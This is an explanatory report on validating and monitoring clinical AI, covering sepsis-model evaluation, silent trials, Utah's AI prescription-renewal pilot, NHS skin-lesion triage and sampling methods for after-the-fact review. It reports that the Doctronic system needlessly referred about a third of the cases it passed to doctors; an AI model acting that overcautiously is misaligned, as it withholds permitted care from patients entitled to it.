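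Its **area under the curve** (AUC) was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains most of the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. Wong and colleagues add that the model also took antibiotics as an input. A model can score well on such a test by "predicting" sepsis that a doctor already suspects and has begun to treat. The Michigan team therefore discarded scores the model produced after clinicians had acted.

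Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing. The Michigan definition is more useful to a hospital that wants a warning, because an alert that comes after the antibiotics is of little help. Still, the 0.63 result was for Michigan, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts the range across outside tests at 0.47 to 0.83, so one hospital's figure would have been a poor guide to another's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other prediction tools also performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in the company's own.

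Epic has since replaced the model. The second version came out in November 2022 and learns from each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

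The new version is clearly better, but it still needs local testing. It scores patients from 0 to 100, and the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer cases. Even with the right cut-off, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

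The second version also shows a problem with testing on archived records. During a patient's first hour in hospital, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count comes back. An archive already contains the blood counts, so a careless test would give the model results before the laboratory had produced them. Wong and colleagues avoided this by leaving out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases at the chosen cut-off, rather than 60%.

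### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system's outputs stay hidden, so a fault harms nobody. The system receives only the data that the hospital's computers send, when they send it. The trial can therefore expose problems such as a blood result that arrives too late, a feed that stops at weekends, or a clinic that uploads its images only after the patients have gone home.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe how much can go wrong. Their model was developed at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which babies with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, would need surgery. Many cases clear up without treatment, but some babies have an obstruction that requires an operation. Babies with the condition usually have repeated ultrasounds for several years, sometimes with tests that involve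 radiation and a catheter.

On past images, the model had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it on images from current clinic visits while the clinical team treated the children as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0%, because the model classed every kidney as obstructed.

The team considered three possible causes. The children in the trial were younger than those in the training data, with an average age of 35 weeks compared with 61. The proportion of left to right kidneys had also changed, and the images looked different even after the same cropping and adjustment. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Then the researchers noticed that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they converted the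 new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85.

No test on the original archive could have found this, because all its images were in the old format. In live use, the model would have recommended every child for surgery.

The 0.85 was not yet a fair result, because the researchers had tried several repairs on the same images and kept the one that worked, which tends to inflate the score. They then rightly retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on new ones. In that trial, the AUC was 0.91, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

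Kwong and colleagues also looked for groups in which the model performed poorly. Sensitivity was above 90% for both sexes, either kidney, every make of ultrasound machine and every postal area with cases to measure. But some of these groups were tiny. The second trial contained only six images of obstructed kidneys in girls. The model flagged all six, and the published interval for sensitivity runs from 100% to 100%. By the exact zero-failure calculation, the true miss rate in girls could be as high as 39%, or higher if several of the images came from the same child.

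The trial also showed that someone with no training could get a prediction in under a minute. Of 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 77% said they most wanted to know whether their child would need surgery, and 68% supported using AI in the child's care. The families who did not support it worried about losing contact with the doctor or felt they knew too little about AI.

Small hospitals may struggle to collect 139 cases. A clinic that sees 20 patients a day, 5% of them with the condition, would need 139 working days. A much shorter silent trial can reveal gross faults, such as a broken connection, even if it cannot measure sensitivity. If the SickKids model had kept its specificity of 69%, the chance of it flagging five unobstructed kidneys in a row would have been 0.31⁵, or about 3 in 1,000. A small hospital could reasonably rely on larger hospitals with similar patients for the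 accuracy figures and use its own trial to check the data feed.

Other hospitals have used silent trials for different purposes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay. The model made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024, and the researchers compared these hidden predictions with the actual stays month by month. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team used the silent period to choose the system's settings and prepare its formal safety case. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends testing with deliberately difficult inputs at this stage,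 such as images distorted by metal implants.

Few silent trials seem to be as thorough as the one in Toronto. Lana Tikhomirov, Melissa McCradden and colleagues reviewed the published ones in 2026 and found huge variation in how researchers ran them and what they measured, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some researchers reported technical measures of little clinical use. Others reported the bare minimum and left out how the model performed in a clinical setting. Researchers also do not agree on what to call these trials, according to the account of the review in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

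There are no formal guidelines for silent trials either. McCradden leads CANAIRI, an international project that is writing some, and hopes that silent trials will become mandatory. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI. Requiring silent trials would help to fill this gap if the requirement also specified what to measure. Otherwise, a hospital could comply by running the software for a month and reporting an AUC.

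Before the trial starts, its organisers need to decide who will promptly review cases where the hidden output indicates cancer but the radiologist reported a normal result. The simplest arrangement is for a clinician outside the treating team to review serious disagreements within a few days and contact the treating doctor if the AI was right. This weakens the blinding slightly, but few patients would want the hospital to wait until the study closed to act.

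### Deciding

The hospital then compares the results with the pass marks it wrote at the start. It can reject the system, restrict it to the patients for whom it passed, repair it and test it again on new data, or move on to a cautious release. Written pass marks are especially useful when a system narrowly fails, because by then people have spent months on the project and want it to succeed.

Approval should apply only to the exact setup the hospital tested, including the software version, the cut-off and how data reach the system. The SickKids model failed because of a file format, a detail few people would have thought to mention in a contract. After an update to any part of the setup, the system may no longer pass.

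### Systems that write or converse

Large language models are harder to test than X-ray classifiers. A system that interviews patients or writes notes can receive almost any input and reply in countless ways, some wrong. The calculations above still work, but only for the kinds of cases the testers thought to include.

Examination results are a weak substitute for testing a system before use. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that GPT-4 reached a passing score on Japan's medical licensing examinations, but that language models taking them sometimes chose options a doctor must never choose. A total score counts these the same as any other wrong answer. A hospital should therefore list the failures it considers unacceptable and count them separately.

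The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. Hospitals can guard against this by testing on their own recent, unpublished cases, provided they keep those cases from the developer until the test is over.

Answers can also change with small changes in wording, and often from one run to the next. Suppose a system gives dangerous advice on a particular question one time in 20. A tester who asks once will miss the problem 95% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, the tester has to ask about 60 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Nobody can do that for every question, so repeated runs are best kept for the cases where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

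Since there is rarely a single correct reply, clinicians usually grade the answers with a **rubric**, a written list of criteria such as "mentions the penicillin allergy" or "tells the patient to seek urgent care". Sun and colleagues want testers to report how well the graders agree, and want at least some of these assessments to use simulated consultations, much as medical schools do. The FDA has its own idea for a competency assessment.

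Raw agreement between graders can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. Two clinicians who each pass 90% of notes at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If they instead agreed on 91% of notes, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is only moderate. The hospital should then rewrite the rubric before it draws conclusions about the AI.

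AI agents need testing at each step of a task. Burugupalli and colleagues warn that a plausible final answer can conceal an earlier failure. Their examples come from drug trials, where an agent might rank hospitals sensibly but use out-of-date information about their capacity. In a clinic, the equivalent would be a well-written referral letter that quotes another patient's blood test. Graders who see only the letter would probably pass it.

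Sun and colleagues hope that better tests will eventually predict which individual cases a system will get right. A hospital could then accept outputs where success is clear, reject them where failure is likely, and send borderline cases to a clinician. This would be a good use of scarce supervision, but they report no trial of it, and its safety would depend on how often the predictions are wrong.

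### What no test beforehand can show

A silent trial cannot show how people will behave once the outputs affect care. Doctors might order more X-rays if the result comes back in seconds, or stop looking at the image themselves because the software has already cleared it. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for measuring how a model behaves under real conditions, but prospective trials, ideally randomised, for learning whether patients benefit.

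Even a live trial in one hospital may not show how much a system will help elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a single-centre trial in which AI assistance during endoscopy cut the share of stomach growths missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 people at 24 hospitals found growths in 1.42% of those examined with AI and 1.25% of those examined without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The procedures also took longer with AI. The two trials measured different things, but hospital staff who had read only the first would have expected a much larger benefit.

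Testing will also miss rare failures. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 cleared X-rays has a missed critical finding, a hospital would need to check 30,000 cleared X-rays and find none. At 34 cleared X-rays a day, that would take almost two and a half years, and the developer would probably have changed the software by then.

A test also cannot measure drift that has not happened yet. The children in the first SickKids trial were already much younger than those in the training data, and patients, scanners and clinical habits keep changing after a trial ends. Great Ormond Street's monthly scores could reveal a decline between January and June 2024, but the hospital would have had to keep measuring to notice one that began in July.

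## Releasing in stages, from every case checked to samples checked

Once a system has passed its silent trial, a hospital can introduce it through **staged release**, reducing the checking at each step if the results so far meet conditions the hospital wrote down in advance. At first, a clinician approves every output before it takes effect. Later, outputs take effect at once and clinicians review all of them soon afterwards. Finally, clinicians review only a sample.

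For software that clears normal chest X-rays, the written plan might look like this:

| Stage | Who checks | Move forward if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A radiologist reads every X-ray the AI calls normal before the report goes out | No critical finding missed in 1,000 X-rays | The AI misses a critical finding (back to testing) |
| Full review afterwards | The report goes out at once and a radiologist reads the X-ray within two days | No critical finding missed in the next 3,000 | The AI misses a critical finding, or the software changes |
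| Sample review | Radiologists read a random 10% each month | (final stage) | As above, or the ordinary miss rate exceeds its limit |

At 34 cleared X-rays a day, as in the British silent trial, the first stage would last about a month and the second about three months.

The middle stage limits harm well, though it is easy to skip. In the earlier example, a fault added 6 errors a day. If reviewers find the fault within two days and the hospital takes one more day to switch the system off, the fault causes up to 18 extra errors, compared with 222 under monthly review and a week to act. Because this stage saves no reading time, a hospital under pressure will want to shorten it.

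Reading the X-ray before opening the AI's draft matters most during prior approval. Otherwise, the hospital may relax its checks partly because reviewers have begun approving drafts without checking them.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals with the company Doctronic follows this sequence, and the state has published much of the paperwork. Doctronic runs a health chatbot and a network of doctors who see patients by video. The state signed an agreement with it in October 2025, and the service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot publicly on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Officials described it as the first state-approved programme in the country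 to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures despite its title, sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. If it finds a newer dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
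3. It asks why the patient takes the drug, whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
4. It either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
5. The pharmacist sees that an AI system approved the renewal, and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. The system is not allowed to start a drug or change a treatment plan. It can renew only the drugs on a 192-entry list, which ranges from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban and includes antidepressants and contraceptives.

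The list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the memorandum gives as an example of a drug for which a recent kidney test is relevant.

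### What the agreement requires at each phase

Published accounts of the three phases conflict. Medical Economics reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check a 10% sample in phase two. The agreement contains neither rule. Its phases are:

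- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients in total, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- **Phase three:** doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter, and review performance and clinical outcomes once a year.

The difference between 250 patients in total and 250 per class matters most for dangerous drugs. The list has nine classes, so a rule for each class would require 2,250 reviewed decisions. The class of drugs that prevent clots has only five entries. If patients requested every drug equally often, about seven of the first 250 requests would be for these drugs. Seven renewals without a serious error are compatible with a true error rate of about 35%. Doctronic could choose to review 250 decisions in each class,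 but the agreement would not require it to.

The agreement also sets no minimum scores for what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs in a sister pilot, has stricter terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

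Even with a pass mark, agreement alone is a poor condition for moving to the next stage. A system could score 99% even if the remaining 1% included a fatal dose of a blood thinner. Reviewers who work for the company also know which score it needs, which may influence their judgment. Also requiring that independent reviewers find no serious errors would help with both problems.

Utah relies on discretion to return the pilot to an earlier phase. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and it can ask for a plan if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations. But no particular error rate or incident automatically sends the pilot back. A software update doesn't either, although Doctronic's proposal promises regular updates. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned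 about this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report giving the numbers of renewals approved and refused, the doctors' agreement rates, complaints, and redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". Doctronic may never learn of a patient who bleeds at home and goes to a hospital unconnected to it.

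About three months after launch, the state had received two of these reports and heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team had also red-teamed the system, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. That assessment is reasonable for honest patients, but it gives less assurance about someone determined to obtain a drug that is on the list and unsafe for them.

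### Testing the first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The table shows them as counts per 1,000 requests, calculated from the percentages that Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget report.

| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor found renewal appropriate | 43 |
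| Neither doctor found renewal appropriate on the information gathered | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with the referral | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The published results also include a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors thought so. This method can only raise the score, because the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had held back. A stricter doctor might have rejected some of the renewals the first approved, but nobody checked those again.

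A rough calculation shows how much the approval rate depends on whose approval counts. Out of 100 recommendations, the first doctor approves 91, and the second approves 6 of the other 9. Suppose the second doctor is as strict as the first and would also approve 91 of the 100. Then 85 of those must be among the first doctor's approvals, so both doctors would approve 85% of the recommendations and at least one would approve 97%. A single doctor's rate of 91% is the fairest of the three figures, but none of them would have met Legion's first pass mark.

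Utah told its medical board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, according to slides in the state's *Healthcare AI*. That could well be true, but second opinions on the held-back cases alone cannot show it. To show it, two doctors would have to judge the same random set of cases, each without seeing the other's answer.

The doctors who withheld approval mostly wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and may have approved the renewal once they had it, so their disagreement did not necessarily indicate an error. Doctronic rated the risk in each disputed case on a published scale, and in the early reports every rating fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

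Agreement between the AI and the doctors doesn't show that a renewal was safe either, because the doctors judged whether it was appropriate on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys and the dispensing record showed only tablets, the AI and the doctor would make the same mistake, and the case would count as a success. To find such errors, a reviewer needs the patient's full medical record or a report of what happened to the patient afterwards.

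The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. The company wants to expand, and its result depends on their judgement, though they may have been scrupulous. The state has since started an independent review, which answers one of Mello's early criticisms. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, had reported that none was planned.

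The sample was also small, according to Fierce Healthcare. If it included 250 requests, the AI would have recommended renewal in 180, and the 91% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

The referrals are the more encouraging half of the results, because the system's mistakes there are on the safe side. It sends 28% of cases to a doctor and is too cautious in about a third of those. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. The state says it is in no hurry for that, with good reason. If tuning removed all 87 overcautious referrals per 1,000 requests, the AI would approve 12% more renewals, all in cases it had previously referred as doubtful. The tuned system should therefore go through prior approval again.

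### What 250 clean cases would prove

If phase one finds no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the 3/*n* rule. If phase two then finds none in 1,000 cases, the limit from phase two alone would be 0.3%. But if Doctronic reviewed only 10% of those 1,000, as Fierce Healthcare reported, and found no serious errors, that limit would be 3%, higher than the 1.2% from phase one.

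These limits are still too low. A wrong referral wastes the patient's time, but a wrong approval can cause serious harm, so the limit should be based on approvals alone. At the early approval rate of 72%, 250 requests yield 180 approvals and a limit of 1.7%. The rule also holds only if the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, the limit for 250 cases rises from 1.2% to 2%.

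A true rate of 1.2% would mean about 12 seriously wrong renewals among the next 1,000 patients, all of whom would have the prescription before a doctor reviewed it. Whether a wrong renewal harms the patient depends largely on how soon that review happens. The agreement sets no deadline for phase two reviews, though state officials have since said that the reviews must come soon after the prescription. A doctor who reviews a renewal the next day can often stop the patient from taking more than one wrong tablet, but after four weeks the patient will have taken nearly all of a 30-day supply.

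Phase three would find rare errors slowly. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and made a serious error in 0.3% of them, it would make about three serious errors a month. A random sample of 5% to 10% of the month's renewals would have only a 14% to 26% chance of including even one. Officials therefore need to find that error rate tolerable before they agree to phase three.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

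On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The signatories complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one is an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

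The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was approving every renewal in phase one, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also told the board that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

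The reply is convincing for phase one, because suspension would protect few patients while a doctor approves every renewal. But the board was worried about unsupervised renewals, and the later phases remove the doctor's approval that makes phase one safe. The promise to cancel if the system misses its benchmarks is also hard to assess because the agreement gives no numbers for them. The American College of Physicians stated the objection more precisely, saying it was concerned by any proposal to let AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time.

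Two weeks later, the state's AI office set out its case more fully in the memorandum of 6 May. It argued that the fair comparison is with how renewals happen in practice, where covering doctors often approve them from a queue after a brief look. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency supply of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and the office cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed.

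The same memorandum contains the best argument against the pilot's design. The office accepts that up-to-date records matter most in long-term illness, and that neither a dispensing record nor one conversation with an AI system reliably captures what has changed. Even so, it decided not to require access to the patient's medical record for renewal. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

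For the riskier drugs, the office proposed much tighter rules:

- **Flecainide**, which controls heart rhythm, would come off the list, as would similar drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots, would require questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply of only 30 days, a visit to a doctor at about day 90 and a doctor's review twice a year after that. Current laboratory results would have to be on file.
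- **Prednisone**, a steroid, would require a doctor's visit at day 60 and every quarter afterwards for long-term users. The AI could not renew short tapering courses at all.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.

The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a statement in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying a cap on damages to renewals in the pilot. The cap was $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

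These proposals addressed concerns that members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had raised publicly, which suggests that the boards should have seen the drug list before launch. According to the state's later slides, one drug came off the list, and the liability terms and the process for certain drugs changed. The office and the board have also set up a joint working group.

### Where the pilot stands

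Seven months in, Doctronic was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service, or the state and the company had continued prior approval for longer than the agreement requires. In both cases, a doctor had approved every renewal up to that point. The results so far therefore cannot show how the system performs without supervision, although news reports often describe it as autonomous. The state also says it lacks robust evidence of benefits, because it scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

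The agreement's 12 months ran until 24 October 2026, with an option to extend once by up to a year. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots, alongside Legion, Nolla and August AI. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that week that the newer pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that the state has brought in outside evaluators. By the time of the slides, officials had about 40 more proposals to assess. With that many companies waiting, a standard set of pass marks would be more useful than negotiating each agreement separately.

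### Skin lesions in the NHS

Some NHS hospitals have gone further than Utah with DERM, software from the British company Skin Analytics that assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. Hospitals use it to sort patients whose family doctors have referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. A dermatologist reviews the lesions it flags as suspicious. At first, a dermatologist also reviewed the lesions it classed as benign before the hospital discharged the patient. Some hospitals later dropped that second review, so they can now discharge certain patients based on DERM's assessment, without a dermatologist seeing the image.

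Supervised use of DERM produced much more evidence than Utah's 1,250 patients. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for Skin Analytics, reported on 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals between July 2021 and October 2022. Among 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes, DERM caught 96.0% to 97.6% of cancers, depending on the software version and the hospital. It marked 15% to 31% of cases as suitable for discharge. Where a biopsy settled the diagnosis, it was also a firmer reference standard than a second doctor's opinion of the same conversation.

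Still, a sensitivity of 96% means that DERM misses one cancer in 25. When dermatologists read every benign result, they could catch some of the missed cancers. Without this second read, the hospital can still compare DERM's suspicious results with biopsies, but that reveals only false alarms. It learns of a cancer that DERM classified as benign if the patient comes back or someone rereads a sample of discharged cases.

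In 2025 NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, recommended DERM for a three-year period while hospitals collect more evidence, including on how well it works for people with black or brown skin. A time limit has an advantage over Utah's open discretion to cancel, because if the evidence does not arrive, someone has to make a new decision to continue.

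## Reviewing individual cases after the event

Once hospital staff stop checking every result the software clears, the hospital finds errors mainly by reviewing records afterwards. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, report that most monitoring of radiology AI relies on small, labour-intensive reviews of past cases. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. A hospital can still learn a good deal from a small review, but how much depends heavily on which cases it picks.

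### Choosing the cases

The simplest method is to draw cases at random, giving every output the same chance of selection. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate and can turn up errors that nobody suspected. But reviewers spend nearly all their time on correct outputs. At the British silent trial's rate of one significant miss in 400 cleared X-rays, a random sample of 100 cleared X-rays would have a 78% chance of containing no significant misses.

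A hospital can also divide the outputs into groups, or strata, and sample at random from each. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, did this with 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, where clinicians could ask GPT-4o for advice. They sampled five age groups in proportion to their size. This kept the sample representative but included only 14 patients aged 60 or over. None of those 14 consultations produced harmful advice, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. To learn about a small group, reviewers have to sample it at a higher rate than the other groups and correct for that afterwards.

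A review plan should specify how many cases to review, not just what percentage. A clinic that renews 200 prescriptions a month and reviews 5% of them checks ten, and finding no errors in ten cases does not rule out an error rate of 25%.

Other reviews start from a trigger, such as a complaint, a clinician's override or a bad outcome. Under a US rule on cervical smears, reproduced by omb.report, a laboratory that finds a cancer or a high-grade abnormality must re-examine any negative smears from the same patient that it received in the previous five years and still holds. Triggered reviews find serious errors by examining few cases, and patients who fall ill deserve an answer. But these reviews cannot measure how often a system errs, because nobody counts the errors that led to no complaint. Overrides also become scarce once no clinician sees the outputs before they take effect.

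Reviewing only cases with bad outcomes also misses unsafe decisions that happened not to cause harm. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed past cases to several AI systems, releasing the evidence step by step as the original doctors would have received it. In the cardiology admissions from one Chinese hospital, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common fault was leaving out an urgent action, which a reviewer who checks only what the AI wrote can easily miss.

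### Weighting a mixed sample

Suppose a system analyses 10,000 X-rays, classifies 9,000 as normal and flags 1,000 as suspicious. Reviewers then read 300 X-rays chosen at random from the normal group and 200 chosen at random from the flagged group.

| | Normal | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases read | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Errors found | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Error rate among cases read | 1% | 10% | 4.6% |
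| Estimated errors in all outputs | 90 | 100 | 190 |

The raw rate of 4.6% is far too high, because flagged cases make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of the outputs. The correction is to multiply each group's error rate by its share of all outputs:

**0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%**

Put another way, each normal case in the sample stands for 30 outputs and each flagged case for 5.

The estimate of 90 missed abnormalities is rough because it rests on only three errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 260, and narrowing it would require reading more normal cases. A simple random sample of 500 would have measured the overall error rate almost as precisely, with a margin of 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.1. But it would have included only about 50 flagged cases, too few to learn much about false alarms.

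If the hospital reviews only flagged cases, it can find only false alarms, as with the biopsies of DERM's suspicious lesions, because the X-rays with disease that the AI passed as normal are all in the unflagged group. Reviewers could read all 1,000 flagged cases and find about 100 false alarms but none of the 90 misses. The hospital might then make the system flag fewer cases to reduce false alarms, which would increase the misses.

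Reviewers can also favour the most informative cases within each group. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, this gives a more accurate estimate than stratification alone. Reviewers must record each case's chance of selection when they draw the sample, because they need it to weight the results.

### What the readers know

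Automation bias can affect reviewers as well as clinicians at the point of care, so reviewers too should record their own judgment before seeing the AI's output. A hospital can test whether this is worth the extra time by hiding the output for one batch of cases. If reviewers disagree with the AI more often in that batch, the earlier reviews were too lenient.

When the output is a piece of writing, reviewers have to see it, but they don't need to know whether an AI or a clinician wrote it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which interviewed 100 patients before urgent care appointments in Boston. Three evaluators rated the AI's and the clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans in random order, without knowing which were which. They rated the two sets similar in overall quality, but found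 the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Eight weeks later, the researchers took each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it in 90% of cases.

Knowing how the case ended can make reviewers too harsh. A faint shadow on an old mammogram looks obvious to someone who knows that a tumour grew there. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme* notes that when screening misses a cancer, the signs are usually hard to see and visible only with hindsight. Chen and colleagues told their reviewers the final diagnosis so that they would recognise the risks, but had them judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. For a single image, I expect that mixing it into a batch of ordinary ones would reduce hindsight bias more, because an instruction cannot make a reviewer forget the outcome.

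Reviewers should also have no stake in the result, unlike the company doctors who reviewed Doctronic's renewals. Agweyu and colleagues used a panel of 30 Kenyan doctors chosen from 162 applicants, although the clinic company's human resources department ran the recruitment. Each doctor first scored 30 practice records, and the researchers compared these scores with answers agreed by four physicians. All 30 passed, but the pass mark was generous because up to half of a doctor's answers could differ slightly from the agreed ones.

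### Settling disagreements and grading harm

Having one reader per case takes less work, but the results may then depend on which reviewer read which case. In the Kenyan review, a second doctor independently read only a random 10% of cases. The panel found potentially harmful AI advice in 115 consultations and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. A single reviewer gave 10 of those 37 ratings, and a later audit found that many of the major concerns were judgement calls.

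Chen and colleagues had three readers with clinical backgrounds score each decision for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and took the middle score. This method can miss a serious risk that only one reader notices. For example, if one reader spots a fatal drug interaction and scores the decision 3, but the other two score it 0, the middle score is 0. A senior physician therefore decided any case in which the harm scores differed by two or more, or in which a reader disputed a critical treatment or discharge. Senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the remaining decisions to check that this rule was catching the important disputes.

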